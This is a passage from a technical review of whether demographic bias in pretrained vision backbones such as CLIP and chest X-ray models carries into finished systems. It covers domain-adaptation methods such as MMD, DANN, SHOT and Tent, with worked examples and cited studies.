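| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | Not reported |

Only the correlations for watermarked pictures were statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. If 30 pictures in a set of 100 show women, one more correct caption among those 30 raises the women's rate by over three points. Splitting each set in half at random and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. Until someone does that, the result is a good reason to distrust a general ranking of backbones, but weaker evidence that their biases really differ from one kind of picture to another.

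### Ten systems that describe pictures and answer questions

To study finished systems, Ramos and colleagues chose ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy (60 to 65 percent) but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, through a projector, a small two-layer network that converts image features into a form the language model can use. They trained only the projector, first on captions and then on instructions and questions about pictures, with the same data and settings for all ten systems.

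The team scored each CLIP model for unequal caption retrieval and for skew in search results. They scored each finished system for unequal performance between groups and for answers or captions that exaggerated links with gender or skin tone. They then calculated 28 rank correlations between the two sets of scores. Most were weak, and none was significant at the 0.05 level. The strongest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system, which are different attributes.

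The scores for unequal performance measure the size of a disparity but not its direction, so a CLIP model that does better on men can get the same score as one that does better on women by the same amount. The team also checked direction, and found that a CLIP model that was better at retrieving captions for lighter-skinned people didn't reliably produce a system that worked better for them.

With only ten models, a nonsignificant result for one pair of measures is, on its own, very weak evidence that the measures are unrelated. According to a table of critical values from the University of Washington, a rank correlation among ten items must reach 0.648 to be significant at the two-sided 0.05 level. By a standard approximation, a true correlation of 0.5 would reach that threshold in slightly over a quarter of experiments. The same approximation gives the observed correlation of 0.61 a 95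 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.90.

If the true correlation were 0.5 in all 28 comparisons, about eight of them should have been significant. The comparisons are not independent, because they share the same ten models, but a moderate link across all these measures still looks unlikely. A link for one particular attribute or task remains possible.

### Whether the language model erased the differences

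Ramos and colleagues attribute their result to convergence. All ten projectors feed the same frozen language model, so training should push their features towards the same arrangement and make their biases more alike. To test this, the team calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of pictures in a collection for each model, then compared the resulting lists between models. The average similarity between lists rose from 0.940 for the original CLIP features to 0.994 for the projectors' output.

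This is weaker evidence than it looks. The team also used cosine similarity to compare the lists, and that measure is high whenever the numbers in both lists are positive and close together. Suppose, to invent an example, that the similarities between pictures average 0.80 in each list, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Two lists with no relation beyond that would still score

0.80² / (0.80² + 0.06²) = 0.994.

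A projector that made all pictures look more alike would raise the score, even if the models disagreed about which pictures were most alike. An ordinary correlation would distinguish this general rise in similarity from agreement between the models, because it subtracts each list's average first.

Even if matching a common language model did make the features converge, designs without one might keep the differences. For example, a developer might train a separate classifier on each backbone. Wang and Russakovsky did see backbones become more alike in bias without a common language model, but mainly when there were plenty of labelled images.

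A shared language model is probably not the whole explanation either. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) had already studied three families of models that did not share a language model. They measured how much each model exaggerated the gender patterns in its data, before and after fine-tuning for tasks such as question answering, and found no consistent link between the two measurements.

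They also pretrained the models for one extra round on captions in which neutral words replaced gendered ones. After fine-tuning, most of these models had smaller group disparities in question answering and retrieval. Changing a backbone can therefore affect the finished system even when a bias score does not predict the effect.

The language side can also add bias. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports experiments that reduced gender bias in one half of a model and left the other half unchanged. In one test on CLIP, debiasing the image network removed the measured gender gap, while debiasing the text network left a gap of 0.052. In PaliGemma 2, which joins an image network to a language model, debiasing the text side reduced the gap to 0.01, and the paper identifies text as the main source of bias. A bias score for the image features would not capture most of the bias in such a system.

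### Chest X-rays and the race a network can read

A developer might also use an attribute probe to look for a backbone whose features reveal less about people's race or gender. Gupta and colleagues worked with Rad-DINO, a frozen backbone for chest X-rays. They trained an attention module to combine features from four of its 12 layers and predict eight findings, such as pneumonia. They then trained probes to predict race from the combined features. They found large group gaps with the layers that encoded race most weakly.

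The probes' AUC for race was between 0.86 and 0.88 when the module used layers 2 to 5, which gave the large gaps, and about 0.95 when it used the last four layers.

The evidence supports no relationship more strongly than a reversed one. The team's detailed results by race, sex and X-ray angle also show large differences between subgroups for the combination of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, which encoded race at about 0.94. The comparison covered only four combinations on a single dataset, and race was easy to predict from all of them.

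The added layers also changed how well a probe could recognise Asian patients. The AUC was 0.88 on the backbone's final features, 0.77 after a small network trained on the findings, and 0.94 after the attention module that used layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. Probing the backbone alone would therefore have overestimated the AUC for the first system and underestimated it for the second.

### Why reading an attribute differs from using it

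Suppose a linear classifier with weights w scores each patient's features, and let δ be the difference between two groups' average features among patients with the same illness. The classifier's average scores for the two groups then differ by w · δ. A probe can tell the groups apart if δ is large compared with the variation within each group, but w · δ can still be zero.

Suppose the two groups' average features differ by δ = (0, 2) and the classifier's weights are (1, 0). A probe can predict the group from the second feature, which the classifier ignores. If the weights are (1, 0.3) instead, the groups' average scores differ by 0.6. The classifier with weights (1, 0) may still be unfair, because it will make more mistakes in one group if the first feature is noisier there.

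Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied six frozen backbones on 230,697 chest X-rays from one hospital. They measured separately how well a patient attribute could be read from the features and how much classifiers used it. To measure use, they removed the part of the features that a linear model could predict from the attribute, retrained a classifier for each of ten findings, and recorded how much its AUC fell.

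| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in use. How well a probe could predict the attribute explained very little more. Removing race barely changed the gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

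In other cases, removing an attribute from the features can shrink a gap. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased linearly readable information about sex, race and age from frozen features. With one backbone, the classifier had wrongly labelled sick patients under 40 as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients in the largest age group. Erasure cut that gap to 5.4 points. With the other backbone, Rad-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gap between Black and White patients did not clearly change with either backbone.

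Kim and colleagues had also removed age, together with two heart conditions, and saw no overall narrowing of the gaps between age groups. The studies' different measures may explain the contrast. AUC within a group depends only on how the classifier ranks that group's patients. If a classifier adds the same amount to every young patient's "healthy" score, their ranking does not change, but more of the sick ones are classified as healthy. Removing age would remove that added amount, which would change the error rates Askari and Golnari measured but not the AUC that Kim and colleagues used.

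Both teams removed only the information that a linear model can recover. A nonlinear probe could still recover sex afterwards, with an AUC of 0.97 in Kim and colleagues' test and 0.99 in the other team's test on Rad-DINO. A more flexible classifier might therefore use the information that remained.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence that stronger encoding goes with larger gaps, in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained networks to diagnose chest X-rays under many different settings. Networks whose features encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger group gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of finding and attribute they report.

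These networks learned their features for the diagnosis itself, so they may have encoded age or race because it helped with that task. A frozen general-purpose backbone encodes such information regardless of the later task, which could explain why the link is weaker for such backbones. No experiment here compares the two situations directly, and Yang and colleagues note that a model may not use what it encodes.

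A low probe score is a poor goal in itself. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that a model may sometimes need that information.

### When a score is informative

A bias score is most useful when the product does the same thing as the test. If a photo search ranks pictures by CLIP's similarity scores, a developer can measure the skew almost directly by running likely queries on pictures like those it will search. A score from a general collection of photographs is a poor substitute, because the ranking of CLIP models by bias score changed so much between sets of pictures.

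A developer who freezes the backbone and trains a new last layer needs to check both the probe score and how strongly each attribute correlates with the label in the training images. Information missing from the features is harder to fix. If a frozen backbone gives two pictures the same features, no layer on top can tell them apart, so poor features for bar soap will limit every classifier built on them.

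Once training remaps the features, through a projector or by changing the backbone, the features' original bias score is only a reason to look for a problem, and the developer has to measure errors in the finished system. Unsupervised domain adaptation usually changes the backbone, so a score taken beforehand can't show whether the adapted model will be fair.

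## What aligning two domains does to a pretrained bias

Feature alignment gives source and target features the same distribution, in the hope that a classifier trained on labelled source images will also work on target images. Alignment can weaken a bias that the backbone learned in pretraining or leave it unchanged, depending partly on how large each group is in the two domains.

### Matching averages in a kernel space

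Two domains can have the same average features but very different distributions, so matching the averages, the simplest way to align them, is not enough. For example, if half the source images have a value of −1 on some feature and half have +1, while every target image has 0, both averages are 0.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects such differences by using a kernel, a function k(u, v) that measures how similar two feature vectors are. If s and s′ are the features of two random source images, and t and t′ those of two random target images, then

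MMD² = E k(s, s′) + E k(t, t′) − 2 E k(s, t),

where E stands for the average. This is the average similarity within the source domain, plus that within the target domain, minus twice the average similarity between the domains. With the kernel exp(−(u − v)²), the example above gives 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77. The same quantity is the squared distance between the two domains' averages after the kernel has implicitly mapped every feature vector into a much larger space. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

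Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, added this term to the usual training loss. Their method minimises

(1/n) Σ_i J(h(x_i), y_i) + λ Σ_l MMD²(source features in layer l, target features in layer l).

J is the classification loss on the n labelled source images, h is the whole network, and λ is the weight on the alignment term. They started from AlexNet, an early convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They froze its first three layers, fine-tuned the next two, and applied the MMD term to the last three. Anything that pretraining left in the frozen layers, such as a strong response to brightness, stays there, and adaptation can only change how the later layers use it.

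### Training against a domain classifier

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes DANN, a method that attaches two classifiers to the same backbone. One predicts the labels of source images, and the other predicts which domain an image came from. The domain labels require no annotation because the developer knows which collection each image belongs to.

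Let θ_f, θ_y and θ_d be the weights of the backbone, the label classifier and the domain classifier, and let L_y and L_d be the losses of the two classifiers. The objective is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = (mean L_y over source images) − λ × [ (mean L_d over source images) + (mean L_d over target images) ].

Training adjusts θ_f and θ_y to lower E, and θ_d to raise it. The domain classifier gets better at telling the domains apart, while the backbone changes to make that harder. With a step size of μ, each step changes the backbone's weights by

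−μ × ( ∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ × ∂L_d/∂θ_f ).

Ordinary training on two tasks would add their gradients, but here the domain classifier's gradient reaches the backbone with the opposite sign. Ganin and colleagues do this with a gradient reversal layer between the backbone and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back.

The domain classifier also gives a rough measure of how far apart the domains are. If its error rate is ε, the distance is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors.

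Alignment can work very well when the two domains share a structure. In a toy test, Ganin and colleagues used two interlocking crescents of points as the classes and rotated them by 35 degrees to make the target domain. DANN classified every point in both domains correctly, while an ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points.

Both objectives penalise a feature that is more common in one domain, whether it reflects the lighting, the camera or the share of women in the pictures. They contain no sensitive attribute or target label.

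### What the error bound covers

Both methods draw on theory that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) set out in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, the bound on a classifier h is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + e*.

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and target domains. Two classifiers may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair of classifiers of the kind under consideration. e* is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier can reach.

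Training on source labels lowers the first term and alignment lowers the second. Computing e* requires target labels, and e* may grow while the other two terms shrink.

The bound also concerns average error over the whole target domain. That average is

ε_T = Σ_g (share of group g in the target) × (error rate in group g).

If the bound limits overall error to 10 percent, the model could still misclassify every image of a group that makes up 10 percent of the target domain. More generally, a group's error can be as high as the bound divided by the group's share of the domain, so the bound guarantees nothing for a group whose share is no larger than the bound.

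We could apply the theorem to each group separately, but aligning the domains as a whole does not necessarily align the groups within them. Suppose a feature is 0 for women and 1 for men in the source domain, and the other way round in the target domain. If both domains are half women, the overall distributions match, but the source and target distributions for women do not overlap.

### When label frequencies differ

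Suppose half the source images show soap, but 80 percent of the target images do. If alignment gives both domains the same distribution of features, the classifier must predict "soap" equally often in both. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source images will then predict "soap" for 50 percent of the target images and mislabel at least 30 percent of them. For any other classifier, the error rates on the two domains still add up to at least 30 percentage points.

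Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a version of this that also covers imperfect alignment:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)².

D_Y measures how much the label frequencies differ between the domains, and D_Z how much the features differ. Both are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The result applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. In the soap example, the bound for perfect alignment is a minimum total error of 3.7 points, far below the 30 found by counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest possible.

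A follow-up paper, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), concludes that methods of this type are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. This overstates the practical problem, since a small difference in frequencies forces only a small error. A rising lower bound means that a low error in both domains becomes impossible, but the actual error need not rise at every step.

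Experiments show the predicted harm. When Zhao and colleagues used DANN to adapt digit recognisers between three datasets with different label frequencies, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then slowly fell. Accuracy on the source training images rose throughout, so a developer without target labels would not have noticed the decline.

Those datasets also differ in how the digits look. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (Siry, Hémadou and colleagues, 2021) avoids this difference by using the same handwritten digits in both domains and changing only their frequencies. Each digit made up 10 percent of the source images and between 5 and 20 percent of the target images. The network classified 99 percent of the target images correctly without adaptation, but only 67 percent with DANN. A looser alignment method, which relies on images forming clusters,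 reached 97 percent, so the loss of accuracy depends on how strictly a method enforces alignment.

Alignment can fail even when label frequencies match. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, source images have feature values spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target images have values spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1½ are positive. A classifier that labels values between −½ and 1½ positive is perfect in both domains. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value spreads both domains evenly from 0 to 1, but the source positives are now in the upper half and the target positives in the lower half. Any classifier's error rates in the two domains then add up to 100 percent.

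Differences within groups can also cancel out in the overall label frequencies. Suppose soap appears in 30 percent of pictures from poorer homes and 70 percent of those from richer homes in the source domain, and these figures swap in the target domain. With equal numbers of pictures from poorer and richer homes, half the pictures in each domain show soap. If training happened to align the features within each group, each group's source and target errors would add up to at least 40 percentage points.

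### An illustration with doctors and nurses

In an invented example, a classifier has to tell nurses from doctors in staff photographs. The source and target hospitals each have equal numbers of nurses and doctors. Women make up 80 percent of the nurses and 20 percent of the doctors in the source hospital, but half of each profession in the target hospital.

The pretrained backbone provides two features, the person's sex and the colour of their badge. Badge colour is the true cue, but it is hard to see and gives the wrong answer for 30 percent of each profession in both hospitals. A classifier that labels every woman a nurse and every man a doctor has a source error of only 20 percent.

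| | Sex | Badge colour |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 20% | 30% |
| Share of source images that point to "nurse" | 50% | 50% |
| The same share in the target, if half the staff are women | 50% | 50% |
| The same share in the target, if a fifth of the staff are women | 20% | 50% |
| Target error in either case | 50% | 30% |

In the target hospital where half the staff are women, sex and badge colour each point to "nurse" as often as they do in the source domain. Both features are therefore already aligned and carry no penalty, so training selects between them on source error alone, which is lower for sex. The adapted model then misclassifies half the people in the target hospital, whereas a model using badge colour would have misclassified 30 percent.

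Giving the classifier both features does not help. When they disagree in the source hospital, sex predicts correctly in 12 cases for every 7 where badge colour does, so the best source classifier still always follows sex. The error bound is also the same for both features, at 90 percent, with e* at 70 percent for sex and 60 percent for badge colour.

The classifier is 50 percent accurate for both women and men, but it recognises every female nurse and no male nurse, a gap of 100 points in true positive rates. With badge colour, the true positive rate would be 70 percent for both.

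If women instead make up 20 percent of both the nurses and the doctors in the target hospital, the sex feature points to "nurse" in half the source images and 20 percent of the target images. A domain classifier that guesses "source" for women and "target" for men would be wrong 35 percent of the time, so the distance between domains on this feature is 2(1 − 2 × 0.35) = 0.6. The distance on badge colour is still 0.

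If the objective is the source error plus λ times this distance, it equals 0.2 + 0.6λ for a model that uses sex and 0.3 for one that uses badge colour. For any λ above one sixth, badge colour gives the lower value, so the adapted model uses it. The target error is then 30 percent, and the gap between women and men disappears.

Sex does not predict profession in either version of the target hospital. The two versions differ only in the share of women, which the developer may not know and which neither objective takes as an input. Whether alignment removes a pretrained shortcut can therefore depend on group shares, which are unrelated to how harmful the shortcut is. Some methods add a fairness term to the objective, but this requires group labels or a way to estimate them.

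This also complicates tests with a control backbone. Suppose the control has no feature for sex and cannot learn one from the source images. In the first version of the target hospital, switching to the control would cut the error from 50 to 30 percent and close the gap, which would look like strong bias transfer. In the second version, the switch would change nothing. An experiment with a single pair of domains could give either result with the same two backbones.

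The penalty can also remove useful features. If bar soap makes up a tenth of the soap in the source images and most of the soap in the target images, a feature that responds to bars will be active more often in the target domain. Weakening that feature then reduces the penalty, even though recognising bar soap depends on it. The network might instead learn to give bars and pump bottles similar features, which would help, but matching the overall distributions doesn't ensure that.

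Real networks have many continuous features and never align them perfectly, so their behaviour will be less clear-cut. Siry and colleagues built a test with much the same structure. They took small pictures of objects from CIFAR-10 and turned one of ten pixels grey. The task was to identify the grey pixel. In the source images, its position always matched the type of object, so a network could use either. In the target images, the two were unrelated.

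Without pretraining, a network trained only on the source images got 95 percent of the target images right, so it had mostly learned to look for the pixel. A network pretrained on ImageNet did worse. Siry and colleagues had expected this because pretraining makes objects easy to recognise and filters out single pixels. Adding DANN hardly helped. The experiment is deliberately extreme and has no social content, but it shows a pretrained preference for the wrong cue carrying over to a new domain.

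### How much of the adapted model comes from the backbone

The choice of backbone can matter more than the choice of adaptation method. *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday objects shown in photographs, clip art and other styles. With the best adaptation method, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet averaged 72.8 percent accuracy over three target styles. ConvNeXt-XL, a much larger network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22K, averaged 83.5 percent without adaptation.

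Adaptation still raised the larger network's average accuracy, to 86.7 percent with DANN and 89.5 percent with CDAN, a related method. But on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, DANN lowered the network's accuracy from 81.5 to 66.2 percent. Different animals are common in different places, so this may be another case of alignment failing when label frequencies differ, though Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation.

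Siry and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining and alignment more directly, by training the same type of network with and without each. The networks learned from labelled pictures on Amazon and then had to recognise office objects in webcam pictures.

| | Without alignment | With DANN |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 27% | 33% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 88% | 84% |

Pretraining added 61 points, and alignment removed four of them. Part of the reason is that the pretrained features already group the same objects together across domains. Siry and colleagues classified each webcam picture by its nearest Amazon neighbours, using ImageNet features without further training, and got 91 percent right, which left little for alignment to improve. On digits, which look less like ImageNet pictures, the frozen features did poorly and DANN often helped.

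*Key Design Choices in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Maracani, Camoriano and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest comparison of backbones. In source-free adaptation, the developer no longer has the source images when adapting to the target domain, so the methods differ from MMD and DANN. One method keeps the backbone frozen, represents each class by the average of its source features, and uses clustering to move these averages towards the target images. This changes the boundaries between classes but leaves any bias in the features unchanged.

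The team ran this method with more than 500 backbones on 74 pairs of domains. A backbone's accuracy on ImageNet alone explained 73 percent of the variation in average target accuracy. Also accounting for whether the backbone was pretrained on ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21k raised this to 90 percent. For a method that retrains the backbone using pseudo-labels, the figures were 84 and 93 percent, but they come from only 59 backbones.

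These percentages describe how well two facts about a backbone predict its accuracy, and developers may have chosen the larger corpus for better architectures. Comparing versions of the same architecture avoids that problem. For ResNet-50, pretraining on the larger corpus raised average accuracy from 49.8 to 58.2 percent with the frozen method and from 55.9 to 62.0 percent with the other method.

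The larger corpus has both more images and different ones. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) kept the number of images fixed. They pretrained three ResNet-50s on one million labelled images each, one using ImageNet, one using a collection of places, and one using iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. They then used each backbone with four adaptation methods on three tasks. Of these studies, this one comes closest to having a control backbone.

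The table shows how many points better one backbone did than another, before and after adaptation.

| Task | Better backbone | Compared with | Lead without adaptation | Lead with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to clip art | ImageNet | Places | 6.3 | 7.5 to 10.7 |
| Bird photographs to drawings | iNaturalist | ImageNet | 8.6 | 3.9 to 5.4 |
| Places in the United States to places in Asia | Places | ImageNet | 7.4 | 4.5 to 9.4 |

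Adaptation did not make the backbones equivalent in any of the 12 cases. It roughly halved the difference between them for birds, increased it for clip art and had mixed effects for places, where it also lowered accuracy with every backbone. So a difference caused by the content of the pretraining corpus can persist after adaptation, or even grow.

Adaptation also helps less with stronger backbones. On the clip-art task, the best method improved accuracy by 20 percent relative to no adaptation with a ResNet-50, but by 7 percent with a Swin transformer. More unlabelled images are unlikely to change this. In most of the tests by Kalluri and colleagues, using only a quarter of the target images lowered accuracy by less than one point. A developer who collects thousands more unlabelled photographs from a new country may therefore gain very little accuracy.

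All four studies measure accuracy, and none compares groups of people. They show how a social bias could pass from the pretraining corpus into an adapted model, but not that any bias has done so. A backbone could keep its knowledge of birds or furniture while losing a particular stereotype, or the reverse. The doctor and nurse example has both outcomes.

### The experiment that is missing

A search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that adapts a biased backbone and a control backbone without labels and then compares their group gaps. The search was limited, so such a study may exist.

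*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review of fairness methods, suggests that the gap is real. According to the review, most research on bias transfer concerns language models, and the only exception in computer vision is the work by Salman and colleagues. The review overlooks Wang and Russakovsky's paper, but neither that paper nor the one by Salman and colleagues covers adaptation without labels.

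Recent work on ordinary training gives no clear reason to expect a particular result. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares models that start from ImageNet weights with models trained from scratch. The pretrained models were generally more accurate, including for the worst-served group, but did not consistently have smaller gaps between groups.

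A more closely matched pair of backbones might come from two points in a single pretraining run. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA faces without labels, and used a separate linear classifier to predict from its features which faces annotators had called attractive. After 49 passes over the data, the classifier was 72.0 percent accurate and its fairness gap between women and men was 3.2 percent. After 200 passes, accuracy rose to 75.8 percent and the gap to 31.7 percent.

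The two versions have the same architecture and training images and differ by less than four points in accuracy, but one has a gap ten times as large. Adapting both to new faces would show how much of that difference remains after alignment. There should be at least two sets of target faces, one with the same share of women as the source and one with a different share, since alignment may remove the bias in only one of them.

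## What pseudo-labels do to groups the model already gets wrong

Unlike feature alignment, self-training relies on guesses about what individual target images show. The developer runs the current model on the unlabelled target images, keeps its most confident predictions as pseudo-labels, retrains the model on them as if they were true labels, and repeats. If most of the pseudo-labels are right, each round improves both the model and the next set of labels, but in a group where many are wrong, the model is trained to repeat its own errors.

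### One round with two groups

In this invented example, the target domain has 800 images of group A and 200 of group B, and the model handles A better.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Target images | 800 | 200 |
| Images above the confidence threshold | 560 (70%) | 40 (20%) |
| Correct pseudo-labels among these | 543 (97%) | 30 (75%) |
| Wrong pseudo-labels among these | 17 (3%) | 10 (25%) |

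Group B makes up 20 percent of the target domain but less than 7 percent of the new training set. Only 4.5 percent of the set's labels are wrong, so it looks clean. Someone who checked 100 labels at random would see about seven images from group B, one or two of them mislabelled.

The harm depends on whether the model's errors have something in common. Training may average out the ten errors in group B if they are unrelated, but if all ten are images of bar soap with the pseudo-label "not soap", the network learns that bars are not soap. Shared errors like these are more likely with pseudo-labels than with careless human labelling, because all the pseudo-labels come from one model with one set of features.

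A common remedy is class balancing, which helps with rarely predicted classes by giving each predicted class similar weight in training. In *Towards Robust and Fair Vision Learning in Open-World Environments* (2024), a loss term that corrects for unequal class frequencies raised the score for traffic lights from 48.9 to 51.9 percent when a model was adapted from synthetic to real street scenes. The paper calls this fairness, but the groups it compares are kinds of object, not groups of people.

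Class balancing may not help group B. If 300 of the 600 pseudo-labels are "soap" and 300 are "not soap", the classes are already balanced, but group B still has only 40 images. A developer who knew which images belonged to group B could count each one 3.5 times to restore the group's 20 percent share. A quarter of group B's labels would still be wrong, and the extra weight would raise the share of wrong labels in the whole training set from 4.5 to 7.4 percent.

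### The rich get richer

In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) studied this effect using labelled and unlabelled images from the same distribution. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 labelled images per class and used the remaining images without labels. Accuracy on cars started high and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When they cut the number of labelled images to 12 per class for half of the classes, including dogs, accuracy on dogs fell as training went on.

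Their theory treats pseudo-labels as noisy labels and traces the unequal results mainly to unequal errors in the model trained on the labelled images alone. To measure the effect, they propose a benefit ratio for each group:

(accuracy with pseudo-labels − starting accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels for all images − starting accuracy).

Zhu and colleagues divide the accuracy a group gains from pseudo-labels by the accuracy it would have gained from true labels, and they consider a method fair if this ratio is equal across groups. Suppose pseudo-labels raise group A's accuracy from 80 to 88 percent, and true labels would have raised it to 90. Its ratio is 0.8. If group B falls from 50 to 48 percent when true labels would have raised it to 80, its ratio is −0.07. Computing the ratios requires true labels, so the measure suits research better than deployment.

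### Adapting without the source images

A hospital or company may receive a trained model but not the images behind it. SHOT, which Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) introduced in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, adapts such a model by freezing its classifier and retraining the feature extractor below it. Let p_k be the probability the model gives to class k for one image, and p̄_k the average of p_k over all target images. The objective is

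L = L_ent + L_div + β × L_pseudo, where

L_ent = −(mean over target images of Σ_k p_k log p_k)

L_div = Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

L_pseudo = −(mean over target images of log p for the pseudo-label).

L_ent is the average entropy of the predictions, which is lowest when the model is certain about every image. A model could minimize L_ent by putting every image in the same class, so L_div rewards spreading predictions evenly over the classes. The weight β controls how much the pseudo-labels count.

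A model can become certain of a wrong label. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a model assigns five classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for an image that belongs to the second class. Lowering the entropy may make the model certain that the image belongs to the first. SHOT therefore takes its pseudo-labels from the arrangement of the target features. For each class, it averages the features of all target images, weighted by their predicted probability of belonging to that class. It gives each image the label of the nearest average, then recomputes the averages and labels once.

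Giving each image the label of the nearest class average can correct the label of a picture of bar soap that the classifier gets wrong, as long as the picture's features lie near those of other soap. If pretraining left the features of bar soap far from those of pump bottles, the nearest average may belong to another class, in which case the pseudo-label passes that weakness on to the adapted model.

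The diversity term doesn't protect social groups either. Suppose half of the 1,000 target images show soap. A model that confidently labels 500 of group A's images "soap" and everything else "not soap" has the best possible score on both L_ent and L_div, even though it labels every group B image "not soap", including those that show soap.

For object classes, SHOT can improve accuracy on those the model often gets wrong and reduce it on some the model usually gets right. Zhang, Shen and Foo (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Pre-Trained Networks in Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, ran it on VisDA-C, where a model trained on computer-generated objects has to recognise 12 kinds of object in photographs. Average accuracy rose from 45.9 to 82.4 percent. Accuracy on knives rose from 6.8 to 95.5 percent and on people from 18.8 to 79.6, but two of the three classes with the highest starting accuracy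 got worse, with cars falling from 75.4 to 55.1 percent and motorcycles from 85.5 to 79.5.

The diversity term probably explains part of this, since it penalises a model that rarely predicts "knife". It has no comparable penalty for failing to recognise bar soap as "soap", so the model can improve on its weak classes without improving on the social groups it gets wrong.

### Lowering entropy while the model is in use

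Some systems have to adapt as new images arrive. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) proposed *Tent*, which lowers the entropy of the predictions on each batch of test images. It leaves most of the network alone and changes only the normalisation layers, which turn each feature x into

γ × (x − μ) / σ + β.

Tent computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch and trains the scale γ and shift β (a different β from SHOT's). The scale and shift make up less than 1 percent of the network's parameters.

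With two classes, let a be the model's score and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) the probability of the positive class. Lowering the entropy changes the score in proportion to a × p × (1 − p). This has the same sign as a, so the score moves away from zero whether or not the prediction is right. The change is largest when the predicted class has a probability of about 82 percent. Because all images in a batch update the same few parameters, a large group can also move a small group's scores across the decision boundary, in either direction.

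Tent works when confident predictions are mostly correct. On ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage, its error rate was 44.0 percent, compared with 49.9 percent when only the normalisation statistics μ and σ changed. Tent also cut the error of a digit recogniser trained on house numbers and adapted to handwriting from 18.2 to 8.2 percent. In the reverse direction, it raised the error from 71.3 to 79.8 percent. Tent could also increase the error for a group that starts with a similarly high error rate inside an otherwise easy target domain, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

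The shared mean and standard deviation are also a problem for small groups, because the majority in the batch largely determines them. *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (2023) criticizes Tent for assuming a large batch from a single distribution, since a clinic may see patients one at a time and from very different populations.

### When the most confident predictions are the worst

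Several later methods update the model only on images where its prediction has entropy below a threshold, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). This should remove bad pseudo-labels, but a model that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong.

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) includes experiments on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird in the training images but not in the test images. When the images of the worst-performing group were split into intervals by entropy, accuracy was lowest in the interval where the model was most confident. The existing adaptation methods in the comparison performed worse on this group than no adaptation.

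The paper's own method, DeYO, adds a second check. It scrambles the object's shape, for example by shuffling patches of the image, and measures how much the pseudo-label's probability drops. If the probability barely changes, the model was probably relying on the background, and DeYO leaves the image out of adaptation. With this check, accuracy in the worst group rose above that of the unadapted model.

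This check probably would not catch a gender shortcut. Shuffling patches destroys a face as well as a stethoscope, so a model that labels a woman "nurse" because of her face would lose confidence on the shuffled image, and DeYO would accept the pseudo-label. The method assumes that shape is the right cue, which is reasonable for birds but not for people.

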